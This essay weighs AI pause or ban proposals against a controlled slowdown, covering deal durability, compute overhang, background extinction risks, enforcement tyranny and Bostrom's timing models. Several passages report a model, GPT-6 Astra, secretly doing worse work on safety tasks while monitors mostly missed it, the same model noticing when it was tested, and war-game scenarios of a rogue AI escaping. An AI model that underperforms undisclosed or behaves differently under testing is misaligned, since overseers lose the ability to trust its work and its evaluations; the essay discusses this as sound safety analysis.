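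A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined how regulation might go in practice. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method, and its AI seems subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worried that an ocean data center would harm fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies elsewhere have copied the method. Months later, in tests, models trained this way appear more inclined to scheme, and the president has to threaten other leaders over a technical score. The commenter doubted that such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

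One of the scenario's authors replied to another skeptic that Plan A can adapt. If developers can't keep AI under control up to the level of top experts, they should pause at a lower level. If the AI researchers need longer than a couple of years, the pause should last longer. That answer is sensible as long as people notice the problem, but the commenter expects a slow and distracted regulator to miss it.

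The two plans also have much in common. MIRI wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and its treaty would create an international body that could relax the rules once developers had credible evidence of safety. Larsen points out that if this body started approving new AI, the world would more or less be following Plan A. In the same debate, a supporter of shutdown described it as Plan A plus two or three more steps. Larsen's stronger objection is that MIRI's draft would slow safety research on present kinds of AI, so some of the years it gained would be less productive.

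### Trusting AI with safety research

Under Plan A, people wouldn't at first have to trust the AI systems that do the research. Astral Codex Ten describes the systems working in guarded data centers, with connections to the outside so slow that copying a system out would take decades. Guards would search visitors for USB drives. AI from other companies and countries would watch everything the systems did and report anything suspicious to humans. Researchers would also build some deliberately untrustworthy AI to see what it would try.

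Once researchers had made the systems more reliable, they could put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. If the job needs 100,000 researcher-years, only one in every 100,000 of those years would have to be useful. The difficulty would be telling useful work from work that only looks useful, since the amount of work is unlikely to limit the plan.

Evidence from 2026 suggests this could be hard. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% on matching tasks presented as research on making AI more capable. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

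Losing three-eighths of the output would hardly matter to a workforce of billions, but hidden bad work could be a serious problem. If a model secretly did a poor job of testing another model for dangerous behavior, people might take the lack of alarming results as evidence of safety.

OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts, so the finding isn't evidence of a plot against humans. OpenAI also thought that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Researchers found the problem by comparing matched tasks, and a slowdown would give them time to run many more such comparisons and retrain models that failed. But they hadn't identified the exact cause, so they couldn't promise that the next model would be better. The result is a stronger argument against handing safety research over to AI hastily in a race than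 against doing it slowly, as Plan A intends.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has repeatedly found that a company's evidence of safety was weaker than its conclusions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In October, METR reviewed a later Anthropic report on the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models. METR's best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of safeguards or training. METR wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

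Plan A would raise AI to the level of top human experts, deliberately giving up the protection that METR considered most important. In its place, the plan would rely on much stronger security than any company has now and on inspectors who could see how each model was trained. Nobody has tested whether that is a good trade. METR's findings at least suggest that governments should have the new safeguards working before they let capabilities rise, which would make the early years of Plan A closely resemble Plan S.

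### Making people smarter

Some supporters of a long shutdown would instead use the time to make people more intelligent. A commenter asked the AI Futures Project why its version of Plan S left this out, and their disagreement turned out to be partly about how hard alignment is. The commenter thought humanity might be further from solving alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. If so, the first job is to produce people who could make better progress, and they could also decide when to build superintelligence, if ever.

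The most promising method is probably reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology to influence which genes children inherit. One commenter thought it very likely that this could raise intelligence by two standard deviations, and fairly likely that it could add three to six. Two standard deviations is 30 IQ points, the difference between an average person and someone in the top 2% or 3%. Enhancing adults looks much harder. A researcher who had proposed editing genes in adult brains now calls that proposal "very overly optimistic", and expects success with embryos to come first, quite likely within a couple of decades.

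If the technology for intelligence enhancement took ten to 20 years to develop, and the children then needed another 20 to 25 to grow up and become researchers, the ban would have to last 30 to 45 years. Extended to 40 years, the earlier estimates of deal decline give a deal about a 17% chance of lasting that long if the yearly risk of failure fell after year five, and about a 2% chance if it didn't. Intelligence enhancement therefore makes sense as a plan for someone who thinks those estimates are far too pessimistic, or that nothing quicker could work.

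Kokotajlo doubts that enhancing human intelligence would help as much as its supporters expect. Enhancing only a few people might produce some brilliant researchers, but enhancing most of the population would take at least 40 years, because each generation would have to get used to the idea. Those researchers also might not work on safety. He notes that many people racing to build superintelligence at Anthropic and OpenAI are already very intelligent, and that cleverer people could race faster. He puts at least as much hope in better public debate and in reliable lie detectors, which could make treaties easier to keep.

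The commenter answered that most enhanced people would probably want to stop the race. The commenter also argued for enhancement in general by imagining a world where everyone was three standard deviations less intelligent. That world might build superintelligence without ever noticing the danger, so it seems odd to assume that the present level of intelligence is the best one. This is a good reason to expect some benefit from enhancement, but it doesn't show that the benefit would arrive before the ban collapsed.

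Enhancement could also make a ban politically harder, because many people who accept the taboo on human cloning would object to choosing or editing embryos for intelligence. Some variants of the plan avoid this problem. Larsen's post for the AI Futures Project lists other conditions under which a halt might end, including progress in alignment, working lie detectors, and "uploads" (computer simulations of human brains).

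### When the pause ends

A pause can also create an overhang of computing power. Kokotajlo thinks that if companies kept building data centers during the pause, they might restart the race with ten or even 100 times as much computing power as they would have had without the deal.

Larsen estimates that with a tenth of the computing power, an intelligence explosion would take about six times as long, and he is 80% confident that the true figure is between 3.5 and eight. If the ratio also holds in reverse, ten times the computing power would shorten an 18-month explosion to three months. A five-year pause during which computing power grew tenfold would then give researchers 60 more months before the explosion but 15 fewer during it, when they would have the most dangerous systems to study. The pause would do their work more harm than good if a month during the explosion was worth more than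 four months before it.

If the deal breaks down, Plan A calls for destroying the chips built since the deal began. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that this leaves a lot of "dry tinder" lying around if nobody carries out the destruction. He would instead limit the number of chips and let algorithms improve. If that deal collapsed, companies that wanted to race would first have to build the hardware, which takes years.

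Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was a very reasonable alternative, but he prefers his own version because governments can destroy chips but can't uninvent an algorithm. Spare chips could also run safer designs that need more computing power. A design that needed ten times as much would be practical within a year or two if computing power were growing quickly. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more dangerous than larger versions of existing kinds, because the methods that control existing models are more likely to fail on them.

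A ban could more thoroughly remove the hardware that would let AI development restart quickly. One commenter on AI 2040 proposed destroying many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. Rebuilding all this might take ten to 20 years, and governments could use that time to revive the deal. China's experience suggests this estimate is plausible. According to another commenter, China has been trying to build its own version of the most advanced chipmaking machine since about 2019 and aims to have it producing working chips by 2028.

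Kokotajlo thought the proposal might be at least as good as Plan A, but he worried about secret projects, because a hidden stock of 100,000 AI chips would be a great advantage in a world that had given them up. The commenter replied that the chips would probably wear out in about five years, and that a secret lab with a brilliant AI but no robots or factories would struggle to take over the world before somebody noticed and bombed it.

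Destroying chips doesn't stop people from thinking of better algorithms. Suppose these cut the computing power needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year. After ten years, the legal limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10^24 operations per training run, would be almost meaningless, because a run of that size would achieve what takes about 6 × 10^28 operations today.

Algorithmic progress would probably be much slower under a ban, because researchers find many improvements by running large experiments. One commenter estimated that about 90% of this progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If a ban eliminated only that share, the computing power needed for training would fall by a factor of three in ten years and 27 in 30 years. Governments could keep up by lowering the limit now and then. The danger would be a single discovery that drastically reduced the computing power needed,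 especially if somebody published it.

Publication has driven much of AI's progress. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses on it. One commenter would therefore make it a serious crime to spread advanced AI methods, and would allow only researchers with security clearances to use them. Kokotajlo is open to the idea, but worries that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

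Secrecy would also make the treaty harder to enforce. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it on a few hidden computers without the other finding out. The deal would then survive only if both were so afraid of superintelligence that they refused to build it even when they could do so undetected. Plan A instead requires companies to publish their methods. That should discourage them from paying for research that rivals would get for free, but one of its authors has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would still have to come from regulators.

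### Pausing early or late

Many people who support a pause in principle would wait until AI is more dangerous. Researchers can study a risky system better once it exists, so they may learn more in a year just before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous than in several years with weaker models. Voters and politicians are also more likely to support a pause when the danger is obvious, and might let it last longer. A rule that takes effect only when a model fails a safety test is easier to pass, too, because companies don't have to stop anything they are already doing.

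If leaders wait until the last moment to stop AI development, they may be too late. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 war games, and he says leaders in them often let the situation become extreme before suddenly agreeing to shut everything down, usually too late. In three or four games, governments had closed most of the data centers by the end, while a rogue AI moved from one group of laptops to another to escape the police. In another, AI systems warned that they couldn't make the next generation safe and recommended a pause, but the humans playing their bosses told them to go faster. Players invented these events, which illustrate how a plan to stop at the last moment could go wrong but aren't evidence of how often real leaders would wait too long.

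Waiting also means relying on the tests. Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra referred to being tested much more often than its predecessor did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that this made its own tests less useful, because the model's good behavior might only be a response to being tested. Tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself to another computer, work only if the model tries, and OpenAI found that Astra could do worse work without disclosing it.

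The less there is to gain by waiting, the better the tests must be. Suppose pausing now would leave a 25% risk, while pausing later would leave 15% if the tests caught the danger in time and 60% if they missed it. Waiting is then better only if the chance of a miss is below about 22%. In Gan's models, starting early was also better unless safety research became much more productive as AI improved.

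Governments can prepare for either choice before they make it. Monitoring equipment and treaties take time to put in place, so a country that plans to pause when a model fails a test has to start work before the failure. MIRI's researchers make the same argument for building an off switch, even for people who doubt that anyone should use it yet. Without an off switch, a test could detect a dangerous model in time, but nobody would be able to stop its development in other countries.

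## Other dangers and deaths while the world waits

Even a completely successful ban can lead to deaths, because other dangers continue while the world waits. The risk from building superintelligence comes mostly from a single transition, and preparation can improve the odds of surviving it. Nuclear war and pandemics, by contrast, threaten the world every year. A trustworthy superintelligence might end most of these recurring dangers, so each year of delay adds another year of exposure to them. How much this matters depends on how high the yearly risk is.

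### The risk of a year without superintelligence

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of several dangers would destroy humanity's long-term potential within a hundred years. He gave AI a 1 in 10 chance, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020) lists two more of his estimates, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers and 1 in 50 for a mixed group that includes dystopias and nanotechnology. If the dangers are independent, the combined chance from everything except AI is about 8.7% a century, or 0.09% a year. Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

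The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced much lower figures. In a summary written with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.074% from nuclear war, 0.01% from engineered pathogens, and less than 0.01% from natural pathogens and other natural causes combined. Extinction here meant a population below 5,000, whereas Ord also counted a permanent collapse or dystopia. For all causes, including AI, the superforecasters said 1% and the experts said 6%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

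Suppose a delay would cut the risk from AI from 30% to 20%. Humanity's chance of surviving would be 70% without the delay. With it, the chance would be 80% multiplied by the chance of surviving all other dangers in the meantime. The delay therefore stops being worthwhile once the combined risk from those dangers reaches 12.5%. The table shows how long that would take. It assumes that superintelligence would remove all the other dangers at once, which favors hurrying.

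| Estimate of the non-AI risk | Risk per year | Years of delay that cancel a ten-point cut |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, everything except AI | 0.09% | 150 |
| Ord, without the unforeseen and mixed groups | 0.04% | 360 |
| Tournament experts, total minus AI | 0.04% | 330 |
| Superforecasters, total minus AI | 0.008% | 1,700 |
| Superforecasters, sum of the listed dangers | 0.001% | 12,000 |

The two "total minus AI" rows are rough, because medians from separate questions can't be subtracted exactly and only some of the experts who estimated the total risk also estimated the risk from AI. But all the figures are far too low to make extinction from other causes a strong argument against a ban of a few decades. The first worked example of a ban included two percentage points of added background risk. A ban would take about 22 years to add that much on Ord's figures, and about 250 years on the superforecasters'.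 The default settings in the Lifeboat Foundation's calculator are far higher than any of these figures.

Newer work hasn't produced a better set of numbers. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen since he wrote *The Precipice*. A commenter on *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing AI?* thinks Ord's figures are many orders of magnitude too high, and puts the yearly chance of extinction by nuclear war at about six in a trillion.

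*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026) argues that when people rank many threats by uncertain estimates, the top threat is likely to rank first partly because someone overestimated it. In the article's simulation, the typical overestimate of the top threat was more than 50,000-fold, though the author calls this figure highly uncertain. AI tops Ord's list, so if the argument is right, it weakens the case for a ban more than the case for worrying about delay.

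Natural dangers can't be very large, because humans have survived for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had a 1% chance of wiping them out each century, the odds of lasting this long would be about one in 500 million. This reasoning doesn't apply to new weapons. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the subject, says further breakthroughs will probably make even more devastating ones possible. If the total risk were ten times Ord's estimate, a 15-year delay would cancel the ten-point cut.

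### When to stop waiting

A simple model of the risk of deploying superintelligence, from 2021, turns this comparison into a rule. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes it as trading accumulated background risk against the one-off risk of the transition. Let *b* be the yearly risk from everything else and *P(t)* the risk from building superintelligence after *t* years of safety work. Then:

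chance of surviving both = e^(−bt) × (1 − P(t))

Another year of waiting is worthwhile if it lowers P by more than b × (1 − P). If research cuts P by a constant proportion *r* each year, the best time to build is when P has fallen to b / (b + r).

In this model, if the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year and the AI risk falls by 10% a year, humanity should build superintelligence when the AI risk reaches about 1%. Starting from 30%, that takes 33 years. If the AI risk falls by only 1% a year, humanity should build superintelligence when the AI risk reaches 9%, which takes about 120 years. It is always right to build it eventually, however dangerous it is, because a background risk that never falls makes extinction certain in the end.

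In the model, a government might also have reason to hurry when humanity as a whole should wait. A government that feared nuclear attack might put its own chance of destruction at 1% a year. It would then do best to build superintelligence once the risk had fallen to about 9%, after 12 years instead of 33. Better safety techniques could backfire. If a new technique cut the risk from 15% to 5%, this government would go ahead, although everyone else would be safer if it waited for 1%.

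*How do AI timelines affect existential risk?* reaches a similar conclusion, that delay tends to lower the total risk when the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and to raise it when the risk from AI is comparatively low. But if P never falls, waiting only adds background risk.

### Can anything else kill everyone?

Some supporters of a long pause think the risk of doom from causes other than AI is close to zero for now. One commenter argues that nuclear war and ordinary pandemics might disrupt civilization for millennia but would leave survivors. Only advanced biotechnology seems capable of killing everyone, and the commenter guesses that without AI it is at least many decades away. On this view, a pause of that length is acceptable if the world works hard on alignment in the meantime.

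The tournament results support the distinction between catastrophe and extinction. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, over 50 times the chance given to nuclear weapons causing extinction. But a catastrophe with survivors could increase the risk of extinction by AI. A war might end the ban and lead desperate governments to build superintelligence with fewer precautions. Another commenter put the chance of a shock like this at around 1% a year, in a world that was otherwise handling AI carefully. If such a shock raised the risk from AI by ten percentage points, the possibility of one would add 0.1 points a year, as much as all of Ord's other dangers combined. Adding this figure to an estimate that already includes shocks among the reasons a ban might fail would count them twice.

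AI may also add to the biological danger it is supposed to remove. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that AI will speed up biological research, bringing people closer to knowing how to make a pathogen that could kill everyone. Superintelligence would end the danger only later, by taking control of the world. If so, a fast race would get through the dangerous period quickly, while a ban at today's level of AI might avoid most of it. A controlled slowdown such as AI 2040's Plan A could have the highest background risk of the three, because the world would spend years with AI at the level of top human scientists. Plan A's guarded data centers are meant to prevent misuse, so the risk would depend on how well they worked.

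### Enforcement and tyranny

Matthew Barnett, who put P(doom) at about 4%, thinks whoever enforced a decades-long ban would eventually need dangerous powers. He considered this a realistic problem because in 2023 he gave a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

Barnett argues that countries would be tempted to cheat on a ban. Governments have tried for years to get rid of tax havens, but some countries remain havens because it is profitable. A country that developed advanced AI alone might profit vastly more. Cheating would also get cheaper over time. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, about a decade of ordinary progress would undo the increase. Better algorithms, which people can invent almost anywhere, would reduce the cost further.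 Barnett concludes that sustaining a ban for more than a few decades would plausibly require a worldwide police state, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join.

To show what this might involve, Barnett borrows a scene from an earlier paper by Bostrom in which everyone must wear a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones that officials monitor around the clock. He adds that the damage could outlast the ban. Decades after reunification, voters in the former East Germany still differ politically from those in the West. Barnett would accept a police state to prevent an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but doesn't think the evidence is strong enough.

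The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that chips keep getting cheaper during the ban. A treaty that also closed the most advanced chip factories would slow the fall in prices, and governments could enforce it by watching a few factories instead of eight billion people. Progress in algorithms is a more serious problem. MIRI's draft treaty restricts research itself, and a government determined to stop people from working on ideas would have to watch what they read, write and say. Barnett's warning therefore applies more to a ban of 40 years than to one of ten.

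Bostrom also lists a drift toward totalitarianism among the ways a pause could go wrong. He argues that under strict worldwide enforcement, AI development could not continue anywhere, so a temporary ban might become permanent, while under loose enforcement, development would continue in the least cooperative countries. A national ban that exempted the armed forces could be even worse, since it would move AI out of public view and make it easier for someone to use it in a coup.

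But racing to superintelligence could concentrate power too. If a company or government learned to control a superintelligence, it might no longer need soldiers, workers or voters. One commenter on Bostrom's paper describes a failure of alignment in which powerful people make AI obedient only to themselves, leaving everyone else at their mercy forever. The commenter thinks this is becoming more likely by the day. Another replied that rulers would have no economic reason to enslave people once machines did everything better. The first commenter answered that rulers also enjoy dominating others. MIRI's researchers think the present course favors authoritarian rule more than a treaty would.

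Superintelligence would probably make a tyranny more durable. Dictators die and their police sometimes change sides, as they did across Eastern Europe in 1989, but a government that relied on obedient machines would be much harder to overthrow. A ban would also keep this technology from the people enforcing it, unless they exempted themselves. But existing AI could already help them read everyone's messages, so a ban would not guarantee that a police state would fall.

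If permanent tyranny counts as doom, as it does in Ord's definition, the comparison needs an estimate of the chance of tyranny both with and without a ban. In the first worked example, the risk was 30% without a ban and 27% with one. If tyranny is impossible without a ban, the ban loses its advantage when there is more than about a 4% chance that enforcing it leads to permanent tyranny in the worlds that avoid other kinds of doom. But if there is a 10% chance of permanent tyranny without a ban in the worlds where AI doesn't cause a catastrophe, the total risk without a ban rises to 37%, and the ban remains better until its own chance of tyranny reaches nearly 14%. Someone who counts only the tyranny that enforcement might cause, and not the tyranny that might follow a race, will greatly underestimate how high a ban's risk of tyranny can be before the ban stops lowering the probability of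 doom.

Someone who thinks humanity can't fulfill its potential without superintelligence could count a permanent ban as doom. Bostrom suggests that a ban could become permanent without anyone intending it, because people might keep preferring to build superintelligence a little later, as swimmers put off getting into cold water. Someone estimating P(doom | ban) should add the probability of a permanent ban unless they would be content with a world of ordinary human progress.

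### Deaths from age and disease

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and old age. Superintelligence might prevent nearly all of these deaths. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only the interests of people alive today. He also sets aside ideas that most educated people would find outlandish, such as the possibility that the world is a simulation.

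His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose yearly chance of dying is about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when:

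(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good.

The only alternative to building AI now in this model is to wait forever, so the 97% isn't an argument against waiting ten years. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call that "now or never" choice a false dichotomy and write that people should take the time to do the job properly. Bostrom's other models do include the option of building it later.

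### A point a year

The simplest of those models has the same structure as the 2021 one, but uses each person's yearly chance of dying instead of humanity's yearly chance of extinction. About 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), or 0.75% of the 8.2 billion now alive. Suppose superintelligence would either save everyone still living when it arrived or kill them all. During a year's delay, 0.75% of today's population would die and lose their chance of being saved, so the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to make up for it. The death rate will rise as today's population ages, so one percentage point per year of delay is a reasonable rule of thumb for delays of a decade or two.

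The exact threshold is a little lower, because people who die waiting lose only a chance of rescue. If superintelligence has a 30% chance of killing everyone, a year's delay has to remove 0.7 percentage points of risk rather than a full point.

Bostrom's formula sets a higher bar for delay. He assumes everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, so that people have 40 years left on average. That would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today will die several decades from now, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than his model implies. The table shows the results of the formula in his appendix, first with his death rate and then with 1%.

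| Starting risk | AI risk falls each year by | Best delay, 2.5% death rate | Best delay, 1% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 8 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 17 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.2 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 54 years |
| 80% | 10% | 14 years | 22 years |
| 80% | 50% | 4.6 years | 5.9 years |

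Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. If research is very fast, a few years are enough, and if it is very slow, waiting often lowers the risk too little to justify the deaths. The more realistic death rate can nearly double the best delay, and sometimes lengthens it much more. But the 54-year delay in the last column is too long, because a constant 1% death rate increasingly understates deaths as today's population grows old.

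The same test applies to researchers' estimates for particular plans. In 2025, Greenblatt estimated a 20% risk of takeover if the leading company spends a few months' lead on safety, and 7% after a ten-year international slowdown. If takeover killed everyone, 80% of people alive today would survive to benefit under the company's plan, compared with 84% under the slowdown if 1% died each year. At Bostrom's higher death rate, only 72% would survive under the slowdown, which makes it the worse option. Lifland's estimates favor the slowdown at either death rate. He put the risks at 60% and 28%, so 40% would survive under the company's plan, compared with 65% under the slowdown, or 56% at the higher death rate.

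A 30-year ban has to lower the risk of doom by much more than a short one to make up for the deaths that occur while it lasts. If 1% of people die each year, about a quarter of those alive today would die during the ban. Even if the ban were certain to hold and cut the risk to 10%, someone who cared only about people now alive should support it only if the risk without it was above 33%.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

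Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. Many people care less about years in the distant future, and discounting those years by 3% annually lengthens the best delay. Most people would also refuse a coin toss that doubled their remaining life or ended it, and allowing for this caution lengthens the delay further. The best delay gets shorter if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. Bostrom finds that most of the best delays are still modest under these changes.

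The timing of safety work makes a bigger difference. Bostrom assumes that safety research advances at a moderate pace until an AI system capable of becoming superintelligent exists. Once researchers can study the system itself, progress is very rapid for some weeks or months and fast for about another year, then slows and eventually almost stops. He sums up the best plan under these assumptions as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It often includes a pause of a few months or years just before full deployment, and in many cases it also involves reaching that point sooner than would otherwise happen.

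This advice conflicts with a ban, which would stop development long before a system is nearly finished. It is closer to the late pause that Christiano and Irving have discussed, and would be just as hard to time. Bostrom assumed the burst of rapid safety progress when building the model, just as Gan assumed the benefit of a pause, so the model can't be evidence that the burst will happen. It also depends on people being able to keep the nearly finished system under control while they study it.

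A further version of the model adds safety tests. Developers don't know how dangerous their system is, but dangerous systems fail tests more often. The best plan is then to deploy soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. The modeled tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The model also assumes that the system doesn't behave differently when it recognizes a test, which Apollo Research found hard to take for granted with GPT-6 Astra.

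Bostrom stresses that his results don't by themselves support any policy, since a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds Bostrom's neglect of future generations alarming, particularly because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to them. In 2003 Bostrom argued that a delay of more than ten million years could be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. When readers made a similar criticism, Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only the living. He considers that approach one component of a sensible moral view and thinks it useful to work out what each component implies.

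Bostrom's results change a great deal if people care even a little about the future. One reader suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, and the death rate is the one Bostrom uses, the best plan for people now alive is to wait nine years and accept a 32% risk. If they gave up 10% of their life expectancy, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk would be 16%.

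Haggstrom also doubts that the model describes what living people want. Most would be appalled to be offered a thousand-year life in exchange for a substantial chance that everyone dies in 2030. Many care about their children's future, or simply want humanity to continue. Bostrom's paper discusses concern for relatives, but he expects it to roughly cancel out, because grandparents might want to wait for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren might want to hurry for their grandparents'. This doesn't cover concern for descendants not yet born. Haggstrom thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

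Another reader tested the 97% figure with a different bargain, one that kills 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The simple model treats this the same as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Almost anyone would call the bargain monstrous, though it is arguably the better of the two because it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to go ahead, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand.

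The gains from superintelligence could also be very unequal. If only a tenth of humanity got the 1,400 years and everyone else died at the usual age, average life expectancy would still rise at any risk below 77%, but any risk would be a pure loss for the other nine-tenths. Bostrom says little about who would get the treatments, which he regards as outside the paper's scope. He argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should move faster, but this argument works only if the treatments reach them. In his models, death is also the worst outcome, and several readers pointed out that a future under a cruel ruler or a hostile AI could be worse.

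Finally, medicine might extend lives without superintelligence. One reader complained that Bostrom treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Another commenter noted that companies spend around $200 billion a year on AI research, while longevity research gets less than $10 billion, and suggested moving the AI money to longevity. A critic of that idea, who still wants AI to slow down, doubts that money would produce medical progress so easily.

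Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that deaths from aging would soon fall by 90%, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, since fewer people would die in that time than in ten years at present death rates. But he notes that progress on aging has been slow, and that hardly anyone has signed up for cryonics, which preserves people's bodies in the hope of reviving them later. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence could speed up medicine, which he sees as another reason to pause late. It is also a reason to prefer a controlled slowdown to a ban, since expert-level AI could work on cures while people studied how to make it safe.

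People who consider both the living and the unborn disagree widely about how much existential risk to accept to get superintelligence a year sooner. In one online discussion, a commenter would accept about 0.1 percentage points when including the danger of outside shocks, but only 0.002 points if deaths were the only harm from waiting. Another participant guessed that society would accept about 0.01 points, and a third thought ordinary moral views were closer to one point.

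These differences can lead people to opposite views of a ban even when they agree on P(doom | ban) and P(doom | no ban). Suppose two people both put the risk of extinction at 30% without a ban and 20% with a ban that lasts 20 years. One counts only people now alive. Without the ban, those people have an average chance of 70% of surviving to benefit from superintelligence. With it, their chance is about 65%, because 1% of them die each year during the ban, so this person opposes it. The other cares mainly about whether humanity has a future, and supports the ban because it raises that chance from 70% to 80%. Both would support a ban that achieved the same reduction in less than 13 years.
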